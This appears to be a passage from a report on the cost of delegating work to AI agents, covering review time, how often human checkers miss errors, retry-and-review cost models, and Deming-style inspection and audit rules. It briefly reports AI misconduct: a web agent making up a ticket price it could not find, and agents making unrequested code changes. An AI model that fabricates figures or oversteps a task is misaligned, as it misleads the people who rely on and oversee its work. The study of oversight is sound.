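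These scores rank models against each other, so they don't provide a new win rate against human experts, and they don't update the 404 or 109 minutes. Under the formula, a better model with a 60% win rate would give a speedup of about 1.5 from one attempt, and one with an 80% win rate would give about 2.1. The ceiling would stay at 3.6 unless review became faster. A better model might speed up review by attaching clear evidence to its work, but its remaining errors might also be harder to find.

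### Timing the whole job

GDPval's speedups are calculated, since nobody timed an expert working through an entire task with GPT-5. METR did time entire tasks in a 2025 trial, and experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. Their times included all the work that delegation creates, such as writing prompts, waiting, checking and repairing, so that work must have taken more time than the tools saved.

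Lijo repeated the analysis with METR's public data, which cover 246 issues (requests to fix or change something in a program). The slowdown is 19% or 24% depending on how one averages the results, and 34% without an adjustment for a chance imbalance between the two groups. The share of issues on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. The range is wide because developers completed each issue only once, with or without AI, so nobody can observe how long it would have taken the other way.

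The tools in the trial are long out of date, so the 19% is weak evidence of what developers would gain or lose today. Even at the time, the result depended on the kind of work. In an earlier experiment that Lijo cites, developers using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a self-contained programming task in 56% less time. The two experiments differed in many ways. One difference is that a short task with a clear endpoint is much easier to check than a change to a large program that other people maintain.

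### Why some work is cheap to check

Checking an AI worker's output takes little effort when someone can judge the result without retracing how the AI produced it. A manager who asks for a larger button on a web page can check the result by glancing at the page. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a person only needs to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Similarly, a developer can write tests that specify what a program should do in certain cases, and the computer runs them after every change.

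For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Several reviewed test results instead of the code because that was much faster. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But a person would still have to check that the tests captured everything the customer wanted, so some of the review time would move from reading code to writing and reviewing tests.

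The effort spent on checking also depends on what the work is for. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where only the demonstration mattered. Another, who worked on code that other teams depended on, told the interviewers, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Other people's code takes longer to read than one's own, and several developers understood an agent's code only superficially. One spent a long time trying to change a font size because the code was unfamiliar.

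A repair can require a second full review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix something, they had to reread the code because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. This supports counting the full review time for each attempt, as GDPval does, although the paper describes that approach as too harsh.

The developers rarely watched an agent work. To keep reviews manageable, they split large jobs into small pieces and agreed on a plan with the agent before it started. Some also set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. A review fraction that counts only the final check leaves out this preparation.

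Checking an AI's work takes more work when context is missing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked people to use an agent to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The answer depended on the day of the visit and whether the family lived in Washington State. The agent usually assumed the family lived outside the state, and only two participants noticed. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed this assumption. In a later experiment by the same researchers, many participants checked the agent's answers by redoing the task themselves, so their review fraction must have been close to 1.

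Some work can't be checked against an agreed standard. Two experts may disagree about whether a presentation is persuasive, as GDPval's graders often did about its deliverables. Evidence of whether a hiring recommendation or a marketing plan was good may arrive only months later. A reviewer can read such work quickly but learn little more than whether it looks plausible. The review fraction can then be low because a proper check isn't possible, rather than because checking is easy.

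### How many errors people catch

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 36 people checked code. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the functions were correct, two had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and two had an error that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

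Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor who relied on reviewers to say when they were unsure would therefore have learned about few of the missed defects.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The defects varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved 75% of those in one task and 8% of those in another, so an overall detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose to plant.

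Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that doubling the time would catch more errors. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, which would fit careful reading. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish success from failure, and eye movements didn't do so reliably.

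The detection rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

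The rates for web research were somewhat higher. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps for the user. In the first study, they gave the agent three jobs at once and could correct it as it worked. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one task, about an aquarium, the agent made up a youth ticket price in six attempts because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

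The second study compared three ways to summarize the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They also took the longest with the checklist, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other two. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

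For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either interface. Accuracy rose only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one.

Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though in such a small group that difference could be due to chance. Participants who missed a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A better display may therefore make checks faster without reducing the number of errors that checkers miss.

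People also miss many errors in work that other people have written. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 review of research on AI-run science, reports that scientists in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors deliberately inserted into manuscripts they reviewed, and that training helped little. These scientists were specialists working in their own fields, so inexperience alone can't explain the low rates in the AI studies.

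Planted errors are an imperfect guide to everyday work. Two thirds of the programming tasks and half of the answers in the third web study were wrong, a far higher share than a supervisor of a good AI worker would see. People may pay less attention when errors are rare. But a supervisor who knows the project and is accountable for mistakes may read more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

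### Why checkers miss errors

Participants in the web studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasized that approach the most, had the lowest detection rate. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on one page, and an overview of the plan won't reveal the mistake. Yet participants also felt lost when a display separated the result from the steps behind it.

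The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used similar shortcuts at work. They often judged the agent's plan instead of the code, assuming the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When an agent used a programming library they didn't know, some simply trusted it. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and interviews can't measure how many errors these habits let through. The programming experiment gives some indication, since its silent defects were the kind that pass the tests.

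Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. This suggests that the effort of fixing an error can affect whether a reviewer catches it. A reviewer who would have to spend hours redoing rejected work has a reason to find it acceptable.

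Automation bias is weaker in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw advice and could change it. They switched to follow incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases in one sample and 9.0% in the other. Forming an opinion first probably helped, but it means doing the task before checking it, which uses up the time delegation should save. The experiment also didn't test whether people would overlook an error nobody had pointed out, which is the more common problem when reviewing an agent's work.

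Long-term use of AI may make people worse at checking its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve, and lose the skills needed to spot mistakes because they no longer do the work themselves. The argument goes back to Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines take over more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier research and have no new data on how quickly the ability to find errors declines. Still, advanced programmers caught over three times as many silent defects as beginners, so a loss of skill could mean that many more defects are missed.

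### When there is more work than reviewers can check

Detection rates from experiments apply to reviewers who have time to check each output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models what happens when they don't. Reviewers must either skip some outputs or spend less time on each. In both cases, the share of errors they detect falls, while the number of errors keeps rising with the number of outputs.

Suppose a reviewer has about 36 hours a week, enough to check 20 deliverables properly at GDPval's figure of 109 minutes each. One deliverable in five contains a serious error, and the reviewer catches half of the errors in the work they check. In a normal week, 20 deliverables contain four errors, and two escape. The company then doubles its AI workers, and 40 deliverables arrive with eight errors. If the reviewer checks 20 and passes the rest unread, they still catch two errors and six escape, three times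 as many as before.

The reviewer also reports two errors each week, so a manager who monitors only those reports would see no sign of the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same point about institutions in general, which respond to the errors they detect while undetected errors can increase without prompting a response. Its model is an argument rather than a measurement, and it assumes that available reviewer time grows slowly through hiring, training and better tools. If the reviewer had instead spread the 36 hours over all 40 deliverables, each would have received about 55 minutes. The number of errors missed would then depend on how quickly the reviewer finds them, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the checking time.

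## When does delegating a long task cost less than doing it by hand?

AI workers fail more often on longer tasks, so people have to review more failed attempts for each usable one. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a simple model of the resulting costs, which Stakenborg revised after a comment from Ord.

### The retry-and-review model

In the revised model, a person gives an AI worker a task, reviews the result, and starts over with a new attempt if the result is wrong. If one attempt in four succeeds, the job takes four attempts on average:

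**expected attempts = 1 ÷ success rate**

Every attempt uses compute and needs a review:

**total cost = expected attempts × (compute + review fraction × task length × wage)**

Doing a task by hand costs the task length times the wage. GDPval's estimate for repeated attempts works the same way, but here the success rate falls with task length, along a Weibull curve with k = 0.7.

Stakenborg assumes that an AI worker takes 80 steps for each hour the task would take a person, at $0.22 a step, or $17.60 an hour. The person costs $150 an hour, including benefits and overhead. Review takes 20% of the task length, which adds $30 an hour. One attempt therefore costs $47.60 for each hour of task length, a little under a third of what the person costs.

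The 50% horizon is 5 hours. *The Half-Life Tax*, Stakenborg's online calculator for the model, gives 2.5 to 5 hours as METR's range for leading models in 2025. With a 5-hour horizon, an eight-hour task has a 38% chance of success and takes 2.6 attempts on average. Each attempt costs $141 in compute and $240 in review, so the expected total is $998, compared with $1,200 by hand.

| Task length | Success rate | Expected attempts | Compute | Review | Total | By hand | Ratio |
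|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 1.3 | $22 | $38 | $60 | $150 | 0.40 |
| 4 hours | 55% | 1.8 | $127 | $217 | $344 | $600 | 0.57 |
| 8 hours | 38% | 2.6 | $369 | $629 | $998 | $1,200 | 0.83 |
| 16 hours | 21% | 4.8 | $1,346 | $2,295 | $3,641 | $2,400 | 1.52 |
| 40 hours | 5% | 19.5 | $13,744 | $23,427 | $37,172 | $6,000 | 6.20 |

The formulas imply a simple rule for when delegation pays:

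**break-even success rate = review fraction + (compute cost per hour ÷ wage)**

At these prices, the break-even success rate is 0.20 + 0.12, or 32%. The success rate falls to 32% on tasks about twice as long as the 50% horizon, so a worker with a 5-hour horizon is worth using on tasks of up to about 10 hours. The same threshold applies to someone who tries the AI worker once and does the job by hand if it fails, because the attempt costs 32% as much as the manual job and saves that job only when it succeeds.

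### Why cheaper chips don't help much

Review accounts for $30 of every $47.60 spent, or 63%. Task length and horizon don't affect this share, because every attempt incurs both review and non-review costs. Stakenborg puts the share at 45 to 70% across plausible settings. Halving the review fraction from 20% to 10% lowers review's share of the total to 46%.

But the range looks too narrow. The calculator's prices run from $0.02 a step for cheap models to $0.50 for leading models on long tasks, which gives review a share of the cost from 95% down to 43%. One of Stakenborg's examples has the share falling to 52% at $0.10 a step, but this must be an error, since cheaper compute makes review a larger part of the cost. The correct figure is 79%.

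Even if compute were free, delegation would still take human time for review. If reviewing an attempt takes 20% of the task length, each attempt at a 40-hour task needs eight hours of review, and five attempts use up the 40 hours it would take to do the task by hand. More than one attempt in five therefore has to succeed for delegation to save time. On the Weibull curve, this requires a 50% horizon above 12 hours. The minimum horizon falls to 7 hours if review takes 10% of the task length and rises to 18 hours if it takes 30%. GDPval's graders needed 27%, which puts the minimum at about 16 hours.

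This floor also applies when the firm is short of supervisors and has plenty of money. Each hour of review yields, on average:

**hours of finished work per hour of review = success rate ÷ review fraction**

When a worker has a 5-hour horizon, each hour of review yields 1.9 hours of finished work on eight-hour tasks, but only about 15 minutes on 40-hour tasks. A supervisor gets more done by doing the 40-hour tasks alone than by delegating them to this worker. If the worker never failed, each hour of review would yield five hours of finished work.

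### The model at 2026 horizons

Stakenborg expected the 50% horizon to double every seven months, from 5 hours in February 2026 to 10 hours in September, 20 hours in April 2027 and 40 hours in November 2027. Progress on benchmarks was much faster, and Claude Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart at 16 hours in May 2026.

For a 40-hour task and a 16-hour horizon, the calculation is:

- success rate = 0.5^((40 ÷ 16)^0.7) = 0.5^1.90 = 26.8%
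- expected attempts = 1 ÷ 0.268 = 3.73
- cost per attempt = 40 × $47.60 = $1,904
- total cost = 3.73 × $1,904 = about $7,100

Doing the 40-hour task by hand costs $6,000, and delegating it costs 1.18 times as much. With a 5-hour horizon, delegating cost 6.2 times as much. The 3.73 reviews take about 30 hours, so delegating saves only about 10 hours of human time. The cost ratio also depends on the shape of the success curve, and would be 1.06 with k at 0.6 and 1.80 with a constant hazard.

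If Faisal's second-hand figure of a work week is right, AI models reached a 40-hour horizon by November 2026, a year ahead of Stakenborg's forecast. Half of all attempts at a 40-hour task would then succeed, and delegating the task would cost $3,808, or 0.63 times as much as doing it by hand. But Stakenborg expected better models to cost more per step. At the $0.50 per step assumed for a 40-hour horizon, the ratio is 0.93.

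The seven-month doubling was already out of date when the model appeared. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 revision of its data, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but Faisal's doubling time for November is still 3.6 months. Stakenborg forecast that a month-long (160-hour) task would have an even chance of success in January 2029. Two more doublings at the 3.6-month rate, from 40 hours to 160, would bring that forward to mid-2027, at least on tasks like METR's.

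OpenAI's measurements of its own research work are much less favorable. With a 40-hour horizon, the Weibull curve predicts that agents succeed on 89% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's October estimate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours. If typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take three hours and six hours, the October results correspond to a horizon of only about three hours. At that horizon and Stakenborg's prices, delegating would cost less than working by hand for tasks of up to about six hours.

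In OpenAI's March results, agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, both well below the 32% needed to break even. Delegating the longer tasks would have cost 2.4 times as much as doing them by hand. By October the success rate on those tasks had risen to 35%, which lowers the ratio to about 0.9. Delegating still costs more for some kinds of work, such as writing serving code, where the success rate is 25%.

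The same calculation gives a horizon of a little over one hour in March, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. Stakenborg's starting point of 5 hours was too optimistic for this kind of work, and the assumed growth rate was too low. This is rough arithmetic from two groups of tasks at one company, but it fits Naam's argument that performance is also growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

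### What long agent runs cost now

Stakenborg's $17.60 an hour is an assumption, and it is hard to check because companies rarely publish what completed tasks cost. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. The median researcher's usage cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. Dividing that by 46 hours of running time (5.7 agent workdays) gives about $50 per running hour. The true average is probably higher, because the heaviest users pull the average bill above the median.

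METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an hour of running time can cover several hours of human work. If OpenAI's agents worked three times as fast as a person, $50 per running hour would be about $17 per hour of human work, close to Stakenborg's figure. If they worked no faster than a person, the break-even success rate would rise from 32% to 53%, and delegation would save money only on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon.

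In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. They apparently valued the agents highly, but the trade was hypothetical, and their answers covered all uses of agents, including short tasks where the model also predicts large savings.

The cost per hour also rises as a task approaches the limit of what a model can do. Ord estimated this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results. At the task length where each model was cheapest per hour, costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

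Ord warned that METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models by several times, and all these models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the amounts. Stakenborg's revised model assumes the same compute cost for every hour of a task, so it probably underestimates the cost of the longest tasks. In the first version, each step cost 35% more on a 40-hour task than on a short one, to allow for the growing record that the AI has to process.

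When a task involves experiments, running the model may be a small part of the cost. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents had continuous access to four servers of H100 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thought its setup was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less.

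METR used these runs to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours to speed up training by another 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000, equivalent to at most 20 hours of human work.

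Running an agent twice may not double the gain, because the second run tends to find the same improvements as the first. METR compares this to picking apples when only some are within reach. A firm should therefore hand the work to a person once the next dollar buys more progress from a person than from the agent, which happens before spending reaches the expenditure horizon.

### What happens when the assumptions change

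Stakenborg's model relies on several simplifying assumptions, and changing any of them can affect whether a 40-hour task costs less to delegate than to do by hand. All the ratios below use a 16-hour horizon, k = 0.7 and the original prices.

| How the 40-hour task is handled | Cost relative to doing it by hand |
|---|---|
| Retry until an attempt succeeds (the original model) | 1.18 |
| Try once, then do it by hand | 1.05 |
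| Try once, then repair a failure in half the manual time | 0.68 |
| Reject failed attempts after a quarter of the normal review | 0.77 |
| Split into five eight-hour pieces, each reviewed and retried | 0.49 |
| Review takes 27% of the task length | 1.44 |
| Review takes two hours, whatever the task length | 0.62 |

The original model treats every failed attempt as useless, so it overstates the time delegation takes. A report with one wrong section may take only an afternoon to fix. In this example, delegation saves time as long as repairing a failed attempt takes less than about 93% of the time needed to do the job by hand. Repairing an early error can take longer than that.

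Reviewers may also need much less time to reject a failure than to approve a success, because they can stop at the first fatal error. This saves little time when a failure looks like finished work.

Splitting the job into five eight-hour pieces brings the largest saving in the table. Each piece succeeds 65% of the time, and a failure wastes one day's work instead of a week's. The saving comes from checking each piece before starting the next. Without these checks, all five pieces would succeed only 12% of the time, compared with 27% for a single attempt at the whole task.

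Many long tasks can't be divided this easily. METR calls a task long only if it can't be trivially divided into independent pieces. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. The calculation also leaves out the time someone spends dividing the work and combining the pieces.

Review time may not grow in proportion to task length. If a two-hour check is enough for a task of any length, as it might be for work with a good set of tests, then review time as a fraction of the time needed to do the task by hand shrinks as tasks get longer. For a large change to a program, that fraction could grow, because the reviewer also has to understand how the parts affect each other. GDPval's tasks took a person about seven hours on average, so its review fraction is weak evidence about how much review a week-long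 task would need.

If we assume that attempts are independent, we underestimate the cost of delegation. METR examined GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor following the retry rule would keep paying for attempts at the tasks the model always fails, without ever getting a success.

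Suppose the mixed tasks succeed half the time, and a person takes over after three failures. If the attempts were independent, delegating would cost on average 0.68 times as much as doing the job by hand, but with METR's pattern it costs 0.98 times as much. If the person takes over after the first failure, the figure is 0.82 in both cases. When failures are this persistent, a supervisor who can't tell the tasks apart beforehand should give up after one attempt, though a second might still be worthwhile with a changed prompt or a different model.

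The cost of doing the work by hand is uncertain too, since METR's task lengths mostly come from people new to the project. If an employee who already knows the project needed only 20 hours for a "40-hour" task, and review time also halved, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 1.62 because the compute bill would stay the same.

Like GDPval's estimate, the original model assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they caught only half, they would accept 63% of attempts at the 40-hour task instead of 27%, and the cost per accepted result would fall from about $7,100 to $3,000, half the cost of the manual job. But 58% of the accepted results would be wrong, and each correct one would still cost about $7,100, before counting any damage from the wrong ones.

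Even an automatic check can produce false successes. Timing a NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes, but the timings vary by chance, so agents that try many changes will sometimes get a lucky result. METR found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but on retesting, their final programs were no faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes met the standard of the contest's maintainer.

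## When does it pay to stop checking?

Factories had to decide how much to check long before AI. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on industrial quality, argued that a factory should inspect either every part it receives from a supplier or none of them. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule, which compares two costs:

**cost per part with inspection = inspection cost**

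**cost per part without inspection = defect rate × cost of a passed defect**

Inspection is therefore cheaper when the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of passing a defective one. Replacing a bad part costs the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

One of Deming's examples is a TV maker that spent $0.30 on testing each circuit. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix once it was inside a TV, so testing paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the company wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit TV. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking paid if more than 0.05% of transactions contained a mistake. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

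The rule says to inspect either every part or none because every part has the same chance of being bad. If inspecting one part saves money on average, inspecting the next saves just as much. The rule also assumes that inspection finds every defect, and that a defect in an uninspected part will show up when the factory tests the finished product. Neither is true of most AI work, because reviewers miss many errors and a wrong figure in a report can reach the client without failing any test.

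### How long a check should last

*Counting the Bandages* replaces the single inspection with a check of any length. It is an October 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, without peer review, and its formula for finding errors comes from wartime research on searching for targets at sea. If an output contains an error, and a checker needs d minutes on average to find it, then:

**chance of finding the error in V minutes = 1 − exp(−V/d)**

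When d is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of errors, a 10-minute check 86% and a 20-minute check 98%. Each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before.

Two costs determine when to stop. R is the time it takes to repair an error that the check finds, and c is the time an escaped error costs whoever has to deal with it later. Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking finds an error with a chance of roughly the error rate divided by d, so it is worth spending only if the error rate is above

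**break-even error rate = d ÷ (c − R)**

Above that rate, the checker should go on until another minute of checking saves only a minute of later work:

**best checking time = d × ln(error rate ÷ break-even error rate)**

In Lijo's example, d is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If the AI worker gets 10% of its outputs wrong, the best check lasts 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. The total in the table covers checking, repairs and escaped errors.

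| Error rate before checking | Best checking time | Error rate after checking | Total cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% | 0.6 minutes |

The third column stays at 0.85% until checking stops. A firm that switches from a model with a 30% error rate to one with a 3% error rate saves more than 11 minutes of checking per output, but its customers receive just as many errors. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile, and reaches that point sooner with the better model. Customers see fewer errors only when the model's own error rate drops below 0.85%.

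Making errors easier to find improves quality even when people still check the work. If having the AI worker attach its sources cut d from 5 minutes to 2.5, the break-even error rate would halve to 0.42%. At a 10% error rate, the best check would take 8 minutes instead of 12, and people would miss half as many errors.

The share of outputs that go out wrong stays exactly constant only if the reviewer reads for the planned time even after finding an error. If the reviewer stops at the first error, 0.60% of outputs go out wrong at a 30% error rate and 0.84% at a 2% error rate, so slightly more wrong outputs get through with a better model. The logarithm also fails if errors don't follow the exponential search formula. The 12-minute check in the example catches 92% of errors, far more than people caught in the experiments on human checkers, so either d is much longer in real work or people stop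 too soon.

When the break-even error rate is high, a firm can lose a lot of time to errors even though checking isn't worthwhile. If errors in a long report take an hour to find on average, the break-even rate rises to about 10%. A firm whose AI worker gets 8% of such reports wrong would then do best not to check them, but it would lose an average of 48 minutes per report to escaped errors. It should count that time when deciding whether to delegate the reports at all.

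The hardest number to find is c. Lijo suggests working backward to the value of c at which using AI stops being worthwhile. The management consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment saved between 7 and 12 minutes by using AI, but their share of wrong answers rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. Using AI was therefore worthwhile only if undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The whole task took about 38 minutes without AI, and a wrong business recommendation would set most clients back by more than the equivalent of 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

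### The cost of trusting a model too much

Reviewers also have to know the error rate. Suppose it is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, and so checks for less than a minute. This saves 12 minutes of working time per output, but the additional escaped errors lose 46 minutes, for a net loss of about 34. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so when the rate is uncertain it is better to check too much than too little.

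Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error let through as 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer largely followed Deming's advice. It usually checked nothing at 2%, always checked everything at 10% and above, and rarely checked only some of the figures. When told the rate was 3% although it was really 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40. When told the true rate, it let none through.

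This test used only one model, with planted errors and with costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave. It does show how much an outdated error rate can harm a reviewer who otherwise follows the rule well.

### Proving that a model is good enough

A firm can't read the error rate off a benchmark, because it depends on the firm's own tasks. It has to audit a sample of outputs thoroughly. If the true error rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of 352 audits in a row finding no error would be 5%. After 352 clean audits, the firm can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below the break-even point. In general:

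**clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ break-even error rate**

Suppose each audit takes 30 minutes, enough to find nearly every error when d is 5. The 352 audits then take 176 hours. If the true error rate is 0.1% and the firm had been checking every output for six minutes, stopping saves about 5.6 minutes per output after allowing for the errors those checks would have caught. The firm recovers the time spent on audits after roughly 1,900 outputs. A busy call center may handle that many in a day, but a firm that produces 50 reports a year would need about 38 years.

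A model's error rate also has to be far below the break-even rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A model with half the break-even rate would get through 352 audits without an error only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it would do so 74% of the time. A firm that allows one error needs about 560 audits. If the auditors find only half the errors, the firm needs about 700 clean audits to support the same claim.

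When the stakes are lower, fewer clean audits are needed to show that review can stop. The AI worker that drafted the briefs in Lijo's experiment made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. This bound is a little too low, because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of filings. With a break-even rate of 4.5%, about 67 clean audits would have been enough, so the firm could have skipped review.

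### Audits after checking stops

SPC for Excel warns that a factory that stops inspecting every part under Deming's rule must still sample enough of them to know that the supplier's defect rate is stable. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, analyzed manufacturing cases and found that following the rule saved money, but in several, the process never became good enough to end full inspection.

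Sampling of this kind measures the error rate but hardly lowers it, since auditing 2% of outputs removes at most 2% of the errors. For this reason, Deming objected to using sampling to screen out bad parts. According to Baudin (2017), he thought it guaranteed that "some customers will get defective products".

If a firm audits 20 of the 1,000 outputs its AI workers produce each day, and the error rate jumps overnight from 0.5% to 5%, the auditors have a 36% chance of finding no errors the next day. They have about a 5% chance of finding none for three days, by which time about 150 wrong outputs have gone out. On average, about 50 errors occur for each one the audits catch. Auditing 10% of outputs would reduce that to 10, at five times the cost. Sampling can therefore protect a firm against a lasting decline in quality only if the firm can tolerate the errors that occur before anyone notices.

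A model update is the most obvious cause of such a jump. The 352 clean audits were of the old model, and the new one may be worse at the firm's task even if it is better on average. Strictly speaking, the firm has to start again. Four updates a year would require about 1,400 audits, or 700 hours at half an hour each. If the provider allows it, the firm can reduce the risk by keeping the old version in service while it audits the new one. New instructions, new tools or a different mix of customers can also invalidate the earlier audits, and these changes are easier to overlook because the model's name stays the same.

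### Which work can run unattended

The formulas treat c as a known average. If nobody checks individual outputs before they take effect, the firm also needs to know what its errors are like.

Errors that do little damage raise the break-even error rate and reduce the number of audits needed. Errors that people can reverse tend to do little damage, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, therefore recommend placing human attention just before actions that are hard to undo. The Paypers' *Adyen adds Klarna to AI agent checkout* describes one example, a shopping service where an agent can prepare a purchase but the shopper has to confirm it.

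Public descriptions of AI agents rarely explain how people can stop an agent or correct its mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and other documents and found that 37 clearly described how to monitor an agent's actions. Only 6 clearly described where someone could stop the agent, 2 how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 how an affected person could challenge it. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, but a customer can't assume they do.

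Errors also need to be visible to someone who will report them. When an AI worker books the wrong date for a haircut, the customer soon notices. When it gives a pensioner a slightly wrong tax figure, both the pensioner and the firm may never find out, in which case the firm will underestimate its error rate.

If errors are independent, a 1% error rate over 10,000 outputs means about 100 errors, usually between 80 and 120, and a firm can budget for that. But copies of a model make the same mistakes, so if one misreads a new refund rule, they all do. The firm may then have thousands of identical errors to correct in one week after months with hardly any. The average error rate is the same, but a repair team sized for that average is too small for such a week.

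Finally, the party that decides how much to check has to bear the loss from escaped errors. If an escaped error causes a loss of 600 minutes and a firm bears only 60 of them, with its customers bearing the rest, the firm's break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, instead of 0.85%. It will stop checking much too early, though this is the right choice given its own losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

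### What happened in customer service

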